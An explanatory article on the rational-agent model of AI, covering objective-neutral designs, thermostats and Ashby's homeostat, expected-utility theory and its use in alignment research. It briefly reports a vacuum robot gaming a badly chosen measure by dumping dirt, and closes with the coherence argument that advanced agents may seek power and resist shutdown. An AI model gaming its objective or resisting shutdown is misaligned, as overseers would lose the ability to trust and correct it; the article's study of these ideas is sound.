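# The rational-agent model in AI and its neutrality about objectives

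## Intelligence defined as success at a given objective

Most research in artificial intelligence (AI) rests on the rational-agent model's definition of intelligence. An agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, and it is intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve its objective. The objective comes from outside the model. The designer of a chess program makes winning the objective, and the designer of a delivery schedule might choose to minimize fuel use or late parcels, but the theory of how to pursue an objective well is the same for both. In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) calls this approach the "standard model" of AI, in which people define a fixed, known objective and the machine pursues it. He finds the same pattern in control theory, operations research, statistics and economics.

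A theory or design is neutral about ends when it works the same way whatever objective someone gives it. This neutrality has made the rational-agent model widely useful. It has also encouraged the conclusion that a very intelligent machine, if one were built, could pursue almost any goal, including goals that people would find worthless or horrifying. Judging how far the model supports that conclusion requires distinguishing several ideas that sound alike.

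### A route planner

Suppose a driver can take three routes from home to an airport. Two start with a toll-free road to a motorway junction (10 minutes, 12 kilometres). From there, the driver can reach the airport by motorway (20 minutes, 36 kilometres, 6 euros) or by country road (45 minutes, 30 kilometres, no toll). The third route follows a toll-free road to the town centre (20 minutes, 10 kilometres), then a bridge to the airport (25 minutes, 14 kilometres, 2 euros).

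| Route | Minutes | Kilometres | Tolls (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 30 | 48 | 6 |
| Town and bridge | 45 | 24 | 2 |
| Country road | 55 | 42 | 0 |

To find a route from home to the airport, a route planner needs a numerical weight for each stretch of road and a test for having arrived. It lists the places it has found a route to, each with the lowest total weight found so far, starting with home at zero. At each step, it takes the unprocessed place with the lowest total and calculates the totals for going one road further. It stops when that place is the airport.

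When the search minimises travel time, it examines the junction first, at 10 minutes, and adds the airport to its list at 30 minutes by the motorway. It examines the town centre next, at 20 minutes, but the bridge would bring the total to 45, so it recommends the motorway. When it minimises distance, it examines the town centre before the junction and recommends the bridge, at 24 kilometres. When it minimises tolls, it recommends the country road, which has none. The same search procedure produces all three recommendations.

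A design is neutral only over some range of objectives, and how wide that range is depends on the design. The route-finding procedure relies on minimizing a quantity that adds up along the route and is never negative on any part of it. A driver who wanted the longest route that visits no place twice would need a different procedure, and on a large map, as far as anyone knows, a far slower one.

### Agents, policies and performance measures

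The standard vocabulary comes from *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The chapter defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. People, robots and programs all qualify, and Russell adds corporations, nations and thermostats. The concept is a tool for analysis, not a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. A pocket calculator fits the definition, but viewing it as an agent does little to explain how it works.

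An agent's history is the sequence of its observations and actions so far. Its policy is the rule that determines what it does in each possible situation. (The textbook's nearest term is "agent function", a mapping from everything the agent has perceived so far to an action.) In principle, a policy could be written as a table with a row for every possible sequence of perceptions. Russell and Norvig estimate that the table for chess would have at least 10<sup>150</sup> entries, while the observable universe has fewer than 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Even if a table were small enough to store, a designer would have no guidance about how to fill it in.

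"Objective" here means whatever an agent's success is measured by, whether a temperature setting, a numerical score or an instruction in English. An objective lets a designer state what counts as success and leave the machine to work out the actions.

In the textbook, an objective takes the form of a performance measure, which assigns a score to any sequence of states of the environment. The score has to depend on the environment rather than on the agent's opinion of how things went, because otherwise an agent could achieve perfect rationality by deluding itself. Russell and Norvig define a rational agent as one that, for each possible sequence of perceptions, selects the available action it can expect to maximize its performance measure, given those perceptions and whatever knowledge its designer built in.

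Whether an action is rational depends on the score the agent can expect from it, given the evidence, rather than the score it gets. If a lorry overturns on the motorway after the driver has joined it, the planner's advice turned out badly but was still rational. However, an agent is not rational if it acts in ignorance that it could easily have remedied. An agent that crosses a busy road without looking is irrational, because looking first would have raised its expected score. A good route planner would likewise check the traffic reports.

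The definition takes the performance measure as given and does not evaluate it. In an example from Russell and Norvig, a robot vacuum cleaner operates in a world of two squares. If its square is dirty, it sucks up the dirt; otherwise, it moves to the other square. Suppose the performance measure awards one point for each clean square at each of 1,000 time steps, and clean squares stay clean. The robot is then rational, because no other agent could expect a higher score. If the measure also deducts one point for every move, the same robot running the same program is no longer rational. It keeps moving between two clean squares, and an agent that stopped once it was sure both were clean would score higher.

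A designer can also choose a bad measure. If the measure is the amount of dirt collected, a rational agent can raise its score by dumping the dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again. Problems like this motivated Russell's later objections to the standard model.

The vacuum robot contains no representation of its objective. Other agents do, and this difference affects how easily a designer can give them a new one. Russell and Norvig compare two ways of building an automated taxi. A reflex agent follows rules that link what it perceives directly to actions, such as turning or going straight on. Those rules serve a single destination, and a designer who wants another must replace them all. A goal-based agent stores its destination separately from its knowledge of roads and of what its actions do, so a designer can redirect it by changing the goal alone. Many routes reach the same destination,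 though, and some are quicker, safer or cheaper than others. To rank them, the agent needs a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes so that preferred options have higher expected values. Within this scheme, a utility function is a performance measure represented inside the agent. One can judge any of these designs against any performance measure, but only those that store the objective separately share the route planner's neutrality, in that a designer can easily give them a new objective.

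### How AI came to define intelligence this way

AI could have started from something other than objectives. In *What Is AI?*, the introduction to a later edition of their textbook, Russell and Norvig classify the field's early programmes by whether the standard is human performance or rationality, and whether the subject is thought or behaviour. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, for instance, cared less about whether their General Problem Solver got the right answers than about whether its reasoning steps matched those of human subjects. Other researchers hoped to use logic to build intelligent systems.

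Russell and Norvig argue that rational action became the dominant approach in AI for two reasons. First, it is more general than correct inference, since an agent can act well without inferring anything, as when a person recoils from a hot stove. Second, it has a precise mathematical standard, and designers can often work backwards from that standard to a design that provably meets it, which is rarely possible when the aim is to imitate people.

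John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, similarly defined intelligence in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The word "computational" separates intelligence from other things that help an agent succeed. A larger fuel tank lets a car reach more places, but only the choice of route is part of the car's intelligence. McCarthy said there was not yet a solid definition that didn't depend on a comparison with human intelligence, because nobody could say in general which computational procedures count as intelligent.

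His emphasis on goals is typical of AI researchers but not universal. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) contains some 70 definitions. Of the 18 from AI researchers, ten explicitly mention goals or ends. Among the exceptions, Roger Schank equated intelligence with getting better over time, and Pei Wang with adapting to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. Some psychologists in the collection include a judgment about ends in their definitions. Howard Gardner's definition requires problems or products that a culture values, and George Stoddard lists "social value" among the marks of intelligent activity. By their standards, someone who skillfully pursued a worthless end would fall short of full intelligence. Legg and Hutter were arguing for a goal-based definition, so their collection is better evidence of how researchers use the word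 than of how they should use it.

### Thin rationality

The model's treatment of objectives comes from an older view of what reason can do, which the social theorist Jon Elster calls the thin theory of rationality in *Rationality*, a chapter of his book *Sour Grapes*. The thin theory requires consistency among a person's beliefs, among the person's desires, and between both of these and the action they are reasons for. A driver who wants only to arrive quickly, believes the motorway is fastest and takes the country road anyway fails the last requirement. Unlike a broad theory of rationality, the thin theory does not assess beliefs and desires beyond their consistency. Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, describes it as an elaboration of the economist's traditional apparatus, in which a person has preferences and a set of feasible options.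 Here, "thin rationality" means the view that rationality requires consistent preferences and effective means but sets no standard for the ends themselves.

Consistency is a real demand, and the usual argument for it shows how little it takes for granted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* sets the argument out as a "money pump". Suppose a woman owns A. She considers B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, and yet she strictly prefers A to C. She should be willing to swap A for B and then B for C. She should then be willing to pay a small sum to swap C for A. She now owns what she started with, minus the money, and a trader could repeat the cycle. The complaint against her is that she has lost by her own lights. Nobody had to decide whether A was worth wanting. (Given a few more conditions of this kind, a mathematical theorem allows one to describe a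 person as maximizing expected utility.)

The idea is old. In a passage that Russell quotes, Aristotle wrote that "we deliberate not about ends, but about means", and that a person assumes the end and considers how best to attain it. Aristotle was describing deliberation here. He did not hold that all ends are equally beyond criticism, since he thought that human life has a proper end.

David Hume came much closer to holding this view. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he argued that a belief can conflict with reason because it represents the world and may represent it wrongly. A passion, such as anger or a desire, represents nothing, just as thirst represents nothing, so it cannot be false or conflict with reason. Hume allowed that people may loosely call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist,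 or when the person chooses means that will not achieve the end, but in both cases the mistake is in a judgment. Where neither mistake is present, he concluded, it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger.

Hume added that it is no more contrary to reason to prefer one's own acknowledged lesser good to one's greater. Thin rationality permits this if "good" means welfare, because a consistent person may care little about welfare. It rules this out if "good" means a higher place in the person's own ranking, because choosing the lower option would then be inconsistent.

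Later writers supplied the mathematics. According to Russell, Antoine Arnauld proposed maximizing the expected value of the outcome in the seventeenth century, and in the eighteenth Daniel Bernoulli replaced external value, typically money, with an internal quantity he called utility. Modern decision theory kept the separation between means and ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside substantial questions about which values are appropriate. Many economists go further and treat preferences as mere dispositions to choose, which leaves even less room to ask whether a preference is good.

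### Three claims about neutrality

Writers on AI often run together three claims:

- A designer may choose any objective for a machine.
- The theory of rationality contains no standard by which to criticize objectives.
- Intelligent systems could in fact have any objective.

The claim about designers concerns engineering. "May" here means that the method leaves the choice open, not that the choice is morally permissible. The route planner and the goal-based taxi are good evidence for this claim, within the limits of the inputs each design can take.

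The claim about rationality concerns which criticisms count as charges of irrationality. Someone who would let the world perish to spare a finger is open to every moral criticism, but on Hume's view their fault is not irrationality.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the best-known form of the claim about what intelligent systems can exist. It holds that an agent's intelligence, whether high or low, places almost no limit in principle on which final goal it could have. A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is a means to something else.

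The orthogonality thesis does not follow from designers' freedom to choose objectives and a thin definition of rationality alone. The route planner can minimise minutes, kilometres or euros equally well, but it understands nothing about roads, drivers or itself. It therefore does not show whether a system that understood a great deal could hold any objective just as easily, or whether the processes that produce such systems could give them any objective.

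The lack of a standard for judging objectives also does not settle which objectives an intelligent system could have. Formal logic tests whether a conclusion follows from its premises, not whether the premises are true, but this does not mean that a person could sincerely believe any premises. What people can believe depends on how minds work. Similarly, what an intelligent system can want might depend on how intelligence works, even if no rule of rationality rules out any particular objective.

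The orthogonality thesis does not depend on thin rationality either. A philosopher might think that an overriding wish to own every teaspoon in the world is irrational in itself, and still expect that someone could build a machine that had this wish and pursued it with great skill.

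## Setpoints and the cybernetic account of purpose

A setpoint is about the simplest objective a designer can give a machine. It is a single value, such as 20°C on a thermostat, at which the machine should hold a measured quantity. The machine senses the quantity, compares the reading with the setpoint, and acts to reduce the difference, or error. It then senses the quantity again and repeats the process. Engineers call this loop negative feedback because the result of each action feeds back to oppose the error. In the 1940s, three researchers proposed that such loops could make purpose a respectable scientific idea.

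### Purpose as control by error

The physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow made the proposal in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The essay became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

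"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" examines an object from outside, recording what acts on it and what it does in return, and leaves its internal structure aside. The paper defines purposeful behaviour as behaviour that "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in space or time, with another object or event.

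Not every machine is purposeful. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its hands do not move toward any final condition. Someone can use a gun for a purpose, but can equally well fire it at random. A target-seeking torpedo is purposeful because its own mechanism guides it to the target.

Rosenblueth and colleagues reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour continuously controlled by the remaining error. A frog's strike at a fly does not qualify, because the movement is probably over before a signal could travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles to correct it. A cat chasing a mouse does correct its path, and it also predicts where the mouse will be and runs toward that spot.

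Teleology, the explanation of things by their ends, had a poor reputation in science. The essay blamed this mainly on the belief that teleology required a cause that comes after its effect. Feedback does not require this. A heater is on now because the room is cold now, and the room's warmth an hour later does not cause the heater to run.

### A thermostat in numbers

Take a heater whose output is proportional to the error. If *s* is the setpoint and *x* the temperature of the room, it supplies heat at the rate *k*(*s* − *x*). The number *k*, called the gain, measures how strongly the heater responds to each degree of error. The room meanwhile loses heat at the rate *c*(*x* − *o*), where *o* is the outdoor temperature and *c* measures how leaky the building is. The temperature stops changing when the two rates are equal, and solving for *x* gives

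*x* = (*ks* + *co*) / (*k* + *c*).

Suppose it is 0°C outdoors, *c* is 1, *k* is 4, and someone sets the dial to 20°C. A room at 10°C gains 40 units of heat an hour and loses 10, so it warms up. At 16°C it gains and loses 16 units an hour, so it stays at that temperature. It cannot settle at 20°C, because the error would then be zero and the heater would be off.

| Setpoint | Gain | Room settles at |
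|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 16 |
| 20 | 9 | 18 |
| 10 | 4 | 8 |
| 10 | 9 | 9 |

With a gain of 4 the room gets 80% of the way from the outdoor temperature to the setpoint, and with a gain of 9 it gets 90%, whatever the setpoint is. The setpoint is the machine's goal, and the gain is a crude measure of its competence. A designer can change either without changing the other. The loop works the same way whether or not the setpoint is sensible, and by 1960 Wiener was warning that a machine might pursue a purpose its makers did not really want.

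A higher gain does not always make a thermostat better at controlling temperature. Suppose the room warms by one degree for every four units of net heat, the thermostat takes a reading once an hour, and both heat flows stay constant between readings. Starting from 17 degrees with the dial at 20, a gain of 4 takes the room to 15.75 and then to 16.06, close to its resting point of 16. A gain of 9 takes it to 19.5, then 15.75, then 21.4, in ever wider swings around 18. Rosenblueth and colleagues described the same fault in a machine that chases a moving light and overshoots further at each turn. They compared it to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, whose hand swings more and more widely as it brings a glass of water to the mouth. They found the resemblance so close that they proposed that the cerebellum's main function is to control such feedback.

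The heater's maximum output also limits which setpoints the room can reach. If the heater can supply at most 12 units an hour and *c* is 1, it can keep the room at most 12 degrees warmer than the outdoors. When it is 0 degrees outside, setpoints of 20, 30 and 100 all leave the room at 12 degrees, and raising the gain changes nothing because the heater is already at full power. When it is 25 degrees outside, the room cannot reach a setpoint of 20, because the heater cannot cool it.

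The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby stated this kind of limit generally in his law of requisite variety, which the Cybernetics Society quotes as "only variety can destroy variety". A regulator with few possible responses cannot cancel out many different disturbances.

### Taylor's objections

The philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the 1943 essay in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, which appeared in the October 1950 issue of Philosophy of Science with a reply and his rejoinder. Some of his objections were to the essay's definitions. It counted any change in a thing relative to its surroundings as behaviour, and Taylor (1950) pointed out that this would make a perfectly still object "behave" whenever other things moved around it.

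His more serious complaint was that it is hard to say which goal a machine has without tacitly relying on the purposes of the people who build or watch it. The essay was open to this objection because it made purpose depend on how behaviour "may be interpreted", and it admitted that the definition was vague. Yet it also held that the purpose of a person's voluntary act is a physiological fact, not a matter of interpretation.

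On a freezing day, an observer who watches only the room sees it settle at 16 degrees and might well conclude that 16 is the thermostat's goal, although the dial is set to 20. A second thermostat, with a gain of 1 and a setpoint of 32, would also settle at 16 in that weather. The observer can tell them apart when the weather changes, because at 10 degrees outdoors the first room settles at 18 and the second at 21. Experiments can therefore narrow down the goal, so it is not simply a matter of the observer's interpretation. But they recover the setpoint only if the observer already assumes that the machine contains a loop of this form, and the 1943 method had set internal structure aside.

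Rosenblueth and Wiener wrote in *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior* that Taylor seemed to object emphatically to almost everything in their earlier paper. In a passage quoted in *The Things We Do*, a later book on behaviour as feedback control, they asked what difference it would make whether a human being or a mechanism was steering a car that was chasing a man. It may make no difference as long as the man stays in view. A single test for purpose in both animals and machines should not depend on what the driver is made of.

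The theory has more difficulty explaining the pursuit of goals that do not exist. A driver who wrongly believes that the man is hiding in a garage will drive to the garage, and a prospector may spend years looking for a seam of gold that does not exist. The 1943 essay described feedback as "signals from the goal", but neither person can be receiving such signals, and the prospector's final condition involves an object that does not exist. Taylor's own view fits these cases more easily, since he explained purposes by a person's beliefs and desires, and people can desire things that do not exist.

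The idea of a setpoint solves part of the problem. A thermostat set to 20 degrees compares the present temperature with that stored value, rather than receiving a signal from a room already at 20 degrees. It continues to do so even if the heater is too weak for the room ever to reach that temperature. A thermostat can therefore be called goal-directed even when its target is unattainable. The prospector's case requires more than a stored number, because he must have some way of representing gold and of recognizing it if he finds it.

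### Ashby's homeostat

A thermostat works only if someone has connected it correctly. In *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, Levine (2026) imagines wiring a thermostat's output to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the temperature falls, the thermostat then cools the room further instead of warming it.

Ashby built a machine that could recover from this kind of mistake. The British Library (2016) describes his homeostat as a bulky device made of military surplus parts, whose single purpose was to regain stability after a disturbance. Ashby was interested in how animals adapt, and he had in mind an organism's essential variables, which must stay within certain limits if it is to survive. Di Paolo (2006) lists body temperature, blood sugar and oxygen intake among them.

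*Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952) gives the fullest account of the machine. The machine had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each unit sent out a current proportional to its magnet's distance from the centre, and the currents from the other three units pushed its magnet one way or the other. Each incoming current first passed through components that set its direction and strength. With some settings, the magnets came to rest at the centre and resisted any push, while with others they swung outward faster and faster.

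Ashby added a second loop to deal with runaways. When a magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closed and a stepping switch replaced the unit's settings with new ones from a table of random numbers. The switch kept moving until the magnet came back within its limits. Four switches with 25 positions each gave 390,625 combinations.

In one test, Ashby used a single unit that fed back into itself, and reversed a connection so that the feedback drove the magnet away from the centre. The first new setting happened to restore stability. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before the fourth worked. He compared the homeostat with an automatic pilot whose makers had connected the ailerons the wrong way round. The automatic pilot would make every roll worse until the plane was lost, whereas a homeostat in its place would make the roll worse only until it became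 large enough to trigger new settings.

The method saves the designer much work. By Ashby's count, an ordinary linear system with a thousand variables needs at least a thousand correct adjustments to be stable, while a system built like the homeostat needs about six specifications. But the search is blind, so each new trial differs from the last without tending to be better. In *Ashby's mobile homeostat*, Battle placed a simulated homeostat in a simulated robot and found that adding units made it slower.

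Ashby also showed how to change what the machine sought. Suppose it keeps its readings between 0 and 10, and measures an outside quantity *a* through a converter that transmits 5*a* − 20. The readings stay within limits only when *a* is between 4 and 6, so the machine ends up holding *a* near 5. If the converter transmits 5*a* + 5 instead, the same machine holds *a* near 0. In another example, a mobile machine that seeks light will seek red places if its sensor has a red filter, and green places if the filter is green. He concluded that the control that selects a goal can be very simple even when the behaviour that reaches the goal is very complicated. Such a design is neutral about ends, even though it has no utility function or reward.

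A trainer could supply the homeostat's objective from outside. Ashby decided that when unit 1 was pushed, unit 2 should move the opposite way. Whenever unit 2 moved the same way, he punished the machine by forcing unit 3 past its limit, which started the switches. After two punishments the homeostat gave the required response, and it did so again in the next two tests.

### Holding a value and maximizing one

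A thermostat stops heating when the room reaches the setpoint. A machine built to make the room as warm as possible would run the heater at full power at every temperature. Objectives like the thermostat's, which favour keeping a quantity at some value or within some limits, are often called homeostatic.

A regulator still fits the mathematics of maximization. In active inference, a theory from neuroscience that Levine sets out, an agent's goal is a probability distribution over the observations it would like to receive. His example is a creature whose distribution puts nearly all its weight on a body temperature of 37°C, so it finds cold surprising and puts on a coat. The theory also gives the agent a separate reason to seek information, but the goal translates directly into a utility function, in which the utility of an observation is the logarithm of its probability under the goal distribution.

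If the distribution is a bell curve centred on 37 with a standard deviation of half a degree, this utility is, apart from a constant, −2(*x* − 37)². A temperature of 36 or 38 lowers the utility by 2 points from its peak, and 35 or 39 lowers it by 8. An agent that maximizes this function holds its temperature near 37. The regulator and the machine that pursues ever more warmth can therefore both be maximizers, but the regulator's function peaks at an ordinary temperature, while the other machine's keeps rising.

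Limits on several quantities also rule out some trade-offs between them. In the homeostat, three perfectly centred magnets did not make up for a fourth that had swung past 45 degrees. A machine that maximized the sum of four quantities, by contrast, could let one collapse as long as another grew enough to offset the loss.

A peak limits how much of a quantity is worth having, but not how much effort is worth putting into keeping the quantity at the peak. At 37.1 degrees the creature still loses 0.02 points, and a capable enough agent could keep reducing that loss with better insulation, spare heaters and a guarded power supply. Replacing the peak with a range of equally good temperatures removes the reward for perfect accuracy but not the reward for certainty, since one more safeguard might always make the temperature slightly more likely to stay in range.

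The homeostat took no such precautions. Its switches stopped at the first setting that worked, much as a satisficer takes the first option that is good enough, and they did not move again until a magnet had crossed its limit. This restraint came partly from its objective and partly from its inability to look ahead. A planner with the same objective could look ahead, so only the objective would restrain it.

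## Utility functions taken from economics

A setpoint specifies which value of one quantity a machine should prefer. Many decisions have uncertain outcomes, so a machine also needs a way to weigh a likely small gain against an unlikely disaster. AI researchers adopted a method from economics in which the agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility. The agent's utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, and an option's expected utility is the average of these numbers, weighted by the probability of each outcome if the agent chooses that option.

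### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences between lotteries satisfy four axioms, one number per outcome is enough to describe how that person ranks every possible lottery. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, and an outcome that is certain counts as a lottery with one entry.

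- Completeness: for any lotteries X and Y, the agent considers X at least as good as Y, or Y at least as good as X, or both.
- Transitivity: if the agent considers X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then it considers X at least as good as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, then it prefers a gamble between X and Z to a gamble between Y and Z, as long as Z has the same probability in both gambles and that probability is less than 1.
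- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some gamble between X and Z to Y, and it prefers Y to some other gamble between X and Z.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function *u* such that the agent considers lottery *L* at least as good as lottery *M* exactly when

Σ *L*(*o*)*u*(*o*) ≥ Σ *M*(*o*)*u*(*o*).

Each sum runs over all the outcomes *o*, and *L*(*o*) is the probability of *o* in lottery *L*.

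Suppose a hospital uses a program to advise on an injured leg. Without an operation, the patient will certainly limp. The operation leads either to full recovery or to the loss of the leg. The program prefers full recovery to a limp, and a limp to losing the leg. The ends of the utility scale are arbitrary, so full recovery can have a utility of 1 and losing the leg a utility of 0. The utility of the limp then depends on what chance of recovery would make the operation exactly as good as the certain limp. If that chance is 70%, the limp has a utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

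| Option | Program's utility | Utility with every preference reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Full recovery (A) | 1 | 0 |
| Limp (B) | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Loss of the leg (C) | 0 | 1 |
| Operation, 80% chance of recovery | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Operation, 60% chance of recovery | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The program recommends the operation when the chance of recovery is 80% and advises against it when the chance is 60%. It can use the same numbers to rank gambles that nobody asked about. A treatment that leaves half of patients with a limp and causes the other half to lose a leg has an expected utility of 0.35, so the program would recommend an operation with a 40% chance of full recovery instead.

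The last column describes a program that reverses all of these preferences. It advises against the operation at 80% and recommends it at 60%, because the patient is more likely to lose the leg at 60%. This advice is monstrous, but the program satisfies all four axioms and is therefore as rational as the first one. The axioms only restrict how an agent's preferences relate to one another, so they don't require it to prefer recovery to amputation.

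Only the relative sizes of the gaps between the utilities matter. As Levine notes, multiplying all the utilities by a positive number and adding a constant leaves every choice the same, so 50, 20 and −50 would do as well as 1, 0.7 and 0. In both cases, the step from a limp down to losing the leg is seven-thirds as large as the step from a limp up to recovery. The theorem therefore gives no way to compare two people's utilities. A patient whose utilities run from 0 to 1,000 does not necessarily care more about her leg than one whose utilities run from 0 to 1.

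The theorem also takes the probabilities as given. If the program advises against an operation that the surgeons give an 80% chance of success, it may assign a limp a utility above 0.8, or it may give the operation a lower chance of success than the surgeons do. Levine points out that without further assumptions, the same behaviour is consistent with many combinations of beliefs and goals. Leonard Savage later proved a theorem that derives both probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences, but it needs stronger axioms.

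Some reasonable-sounding objectives violate the axioms. If C is the patient's death, continuity requires that some risk of death, perhaps a tiny one, be worth taking to cure a limp. A designer who wants the program never to accept added risk of death for a better gait cannot express that rule as a utility function over these three outcomes.

The independence axiom can conflict with a preference for fairness. Suppose a hospital administrator has one kidney and two equally suitable patients. She does not mind which of them receives it, but she would rather toss a coin than pick one herself. If the only outcomes are "the first patient gets the kidney" and "the second patient gets the kidney", both have the same utility, and so does the coin toss, so no utility function over those two outcomes can represent her preference. One solution is to describe the outcomes more finely, so that getting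 a kidney by a fair draw differs from getting it by someone's choice. That seems sensible in this case, but any preference can be made consistent with the axiom by redescribing the outcomes.

### From economics into AI

Von Neumann and Morgenstern started with preferences and derived utilities from them. The hospital program's utility of 1 for recovery records its preference for recovery and is not the reason for it. AI designers usually start with the utility function and then build a program that makes the choices it implies.

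Most early AI programs did not use a utility function. Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver, from the late 1950s, used means-ends analysis. The program compares its present situation with the goal, picks a difference between them, and searches for an operation that reduces differences of that kind. If it cannot yet perform the operation, making the operation possible becomes a new goal, to which it applies the same method. Newell and Simon illustrated this with a parent taking a child to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car can reduce. But the car won't start without a new battery, so the next goal is to get one from a repair shop.

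Like a thermostat, the General Problem Solver acts to reduce a difference, but it can handle many kinds of difference and set intermediate goals. Its goal is still a test that a situation either passes or fails, which is enough when each operation has a known result. Suppose the car needs a new battery to get the child to school, and the repair shop has the right one only six times in ten. A taxi would certainly arrive but costs more. The goal of having the child at school does not settle whether the extra certainty is worth the extra money.

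According to Russell, AI researchers began to deal with uncertainty in the 1980s. Some expert systems, which applied rules from human specialists, used improvised arithmetic to combine uncertain facts. Probability theory then became the dominant tool, largely because Judea Pearl and others developed Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables with arrows showing direct dependencies and a table of probabilities for each variable.

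A hospital could use such a network to calculate that an operation has an 80% chance of success, but not to decide whether 80% is high enough. Decision analysts had a method for such decisions, the influence diagram, which adds two kinds of node to the network, one for the choices an agent can make and one for the utility of the results. A program can then calculate which choice has the highest expected utility.

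Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook made the rational agent the organizing idea for the whole field of AI. In that framework, older goal-seeking programs are a special case in which situations that meet the goal have a utility of 1 and all others 0. A route planner also fits, since minimizing travel time is the same as maximizing its negative.

### Utility maximization in alignment research

Utility maximization now also shapes much of the research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems act according to human values or intentions. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) started from four highly cited papers on training AI systems with human preferences or feedback. They collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited the four, ranked them by citations, and discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing. Two annotators read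 the remaining 94 papers and judged that 87% used utility maximization, explicitly or implicitly. They also found that 82% treated preferences as a stand-in for values and 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values.

The annotators agreed 84% of the time about whether a paper used utility maximization, but two people who each answered "yes" at random for 87% of papers would agree about 77% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, on a scale where 0 is the chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The mean kappa was only 0.365. Smart and colleagues also report a score of 0.685 on a statistic meant for lopsided answers, but that statistic is just the raw agreement on a different scale. The 87% is a rough estimate because the annotators found the category hard to apply.

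The choice of starting papers also pushes the figure up. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method at the centre of this literature, people compare pairs of answers from a model. Researchers fit a numerical score to those comparisons and train the model to produce high-scoring answers. Nearly any paper that uses the method will count as utility maximization, and Smart and colleagues say the result is not surprising. The survey covers well-cited work around one family of methods, so it does not show how common the approach is in AI generally.

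Smart and colleagues argue that this approach commits researchers to treating values as individual, static and reducible to a single dimension. The theorem does not require all of this, since a utility function can give weight to other people's welfare, to fairness or to the survival of a language. But the completeness axiom does require the agent to rank every pair of lotteries, however different the values at stake, and the other axioms then place all the lotteries on one scale. Critics of the argument that advanced AI systems will maximize utility have focused on completeness.

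### Every policy maximizes some utility function

The axioms also allow any policy, however foolish, to count as maximizing expected utility. A utility function can assign 1 to a history if every action in it is one that the policy would take at that point, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy is certain to get 1, the highest possible utility.

The thermostat wired to an air conditioner maximizes a function that assigns 1 to histories in which it makes a cold room colder. The woman in the money pump maximizes a function that assigns a high value to making her circle of trades, and measured by that function she has lost nothing.

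The construction does not contradict the theorem, because the theorem applies to whatever set of outcomes one chooses. If the outcomes are the things the woman ends up owning, including her money, her trades leave her worse off and reveal a fault in her preferences. If the outcomes are entire histories, no choice she makes can reveal a fault. The B she accepted on Monday and the B she gave up on Tuesday belong to different histories, so she need not value them equally. This is the same move that made room for the administrator's coin toss, taken to its limit. Restricting outcomes to the final state of the world would block the move, but it would also exclude things people do care about, such as whether someone kept a promise. (Splitting a utility function over histories into a reward for each step takes a further axiom.)

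The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used this point to question whether knowing that an AI system maximizes expected utility helps much in predicting its behaviour. Fernandez restates Shah's argument in *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*. Any behaviour maximizes some utility function, but not all behaviour is directed at a goal. A system that maximizes some utility function therefore need not have a goal in the ordinary sense.

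Fernandez accepts the logic but thinks it misses a connection: an agent's behaviour will look goal-directed where it is useful to model the agent as a maximizer. Describing a chess program as trying to win helps people predict its moves in new positions. The function constructed from a policy has no such use, because one must already know the policy to write the function down. The important question is therefore whether a simple utility function fits an agent's behaviour. The four axioms cannot answer it, because they do not require simplicity.

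### Will advanced agents become expected-utility maximizers?

Many writers on AI safety have argued that competence itself will turn machines into expected-utility maximizers. Their case rests on dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, sets out the usual "coherence argument" as follows:

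1. Certain theorems show that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless one can represent it as maximizing expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will therefore be representable as maximizing expected utility.

People who make this argument often add that such agents will probably seek power and resist attempts to shut them down.

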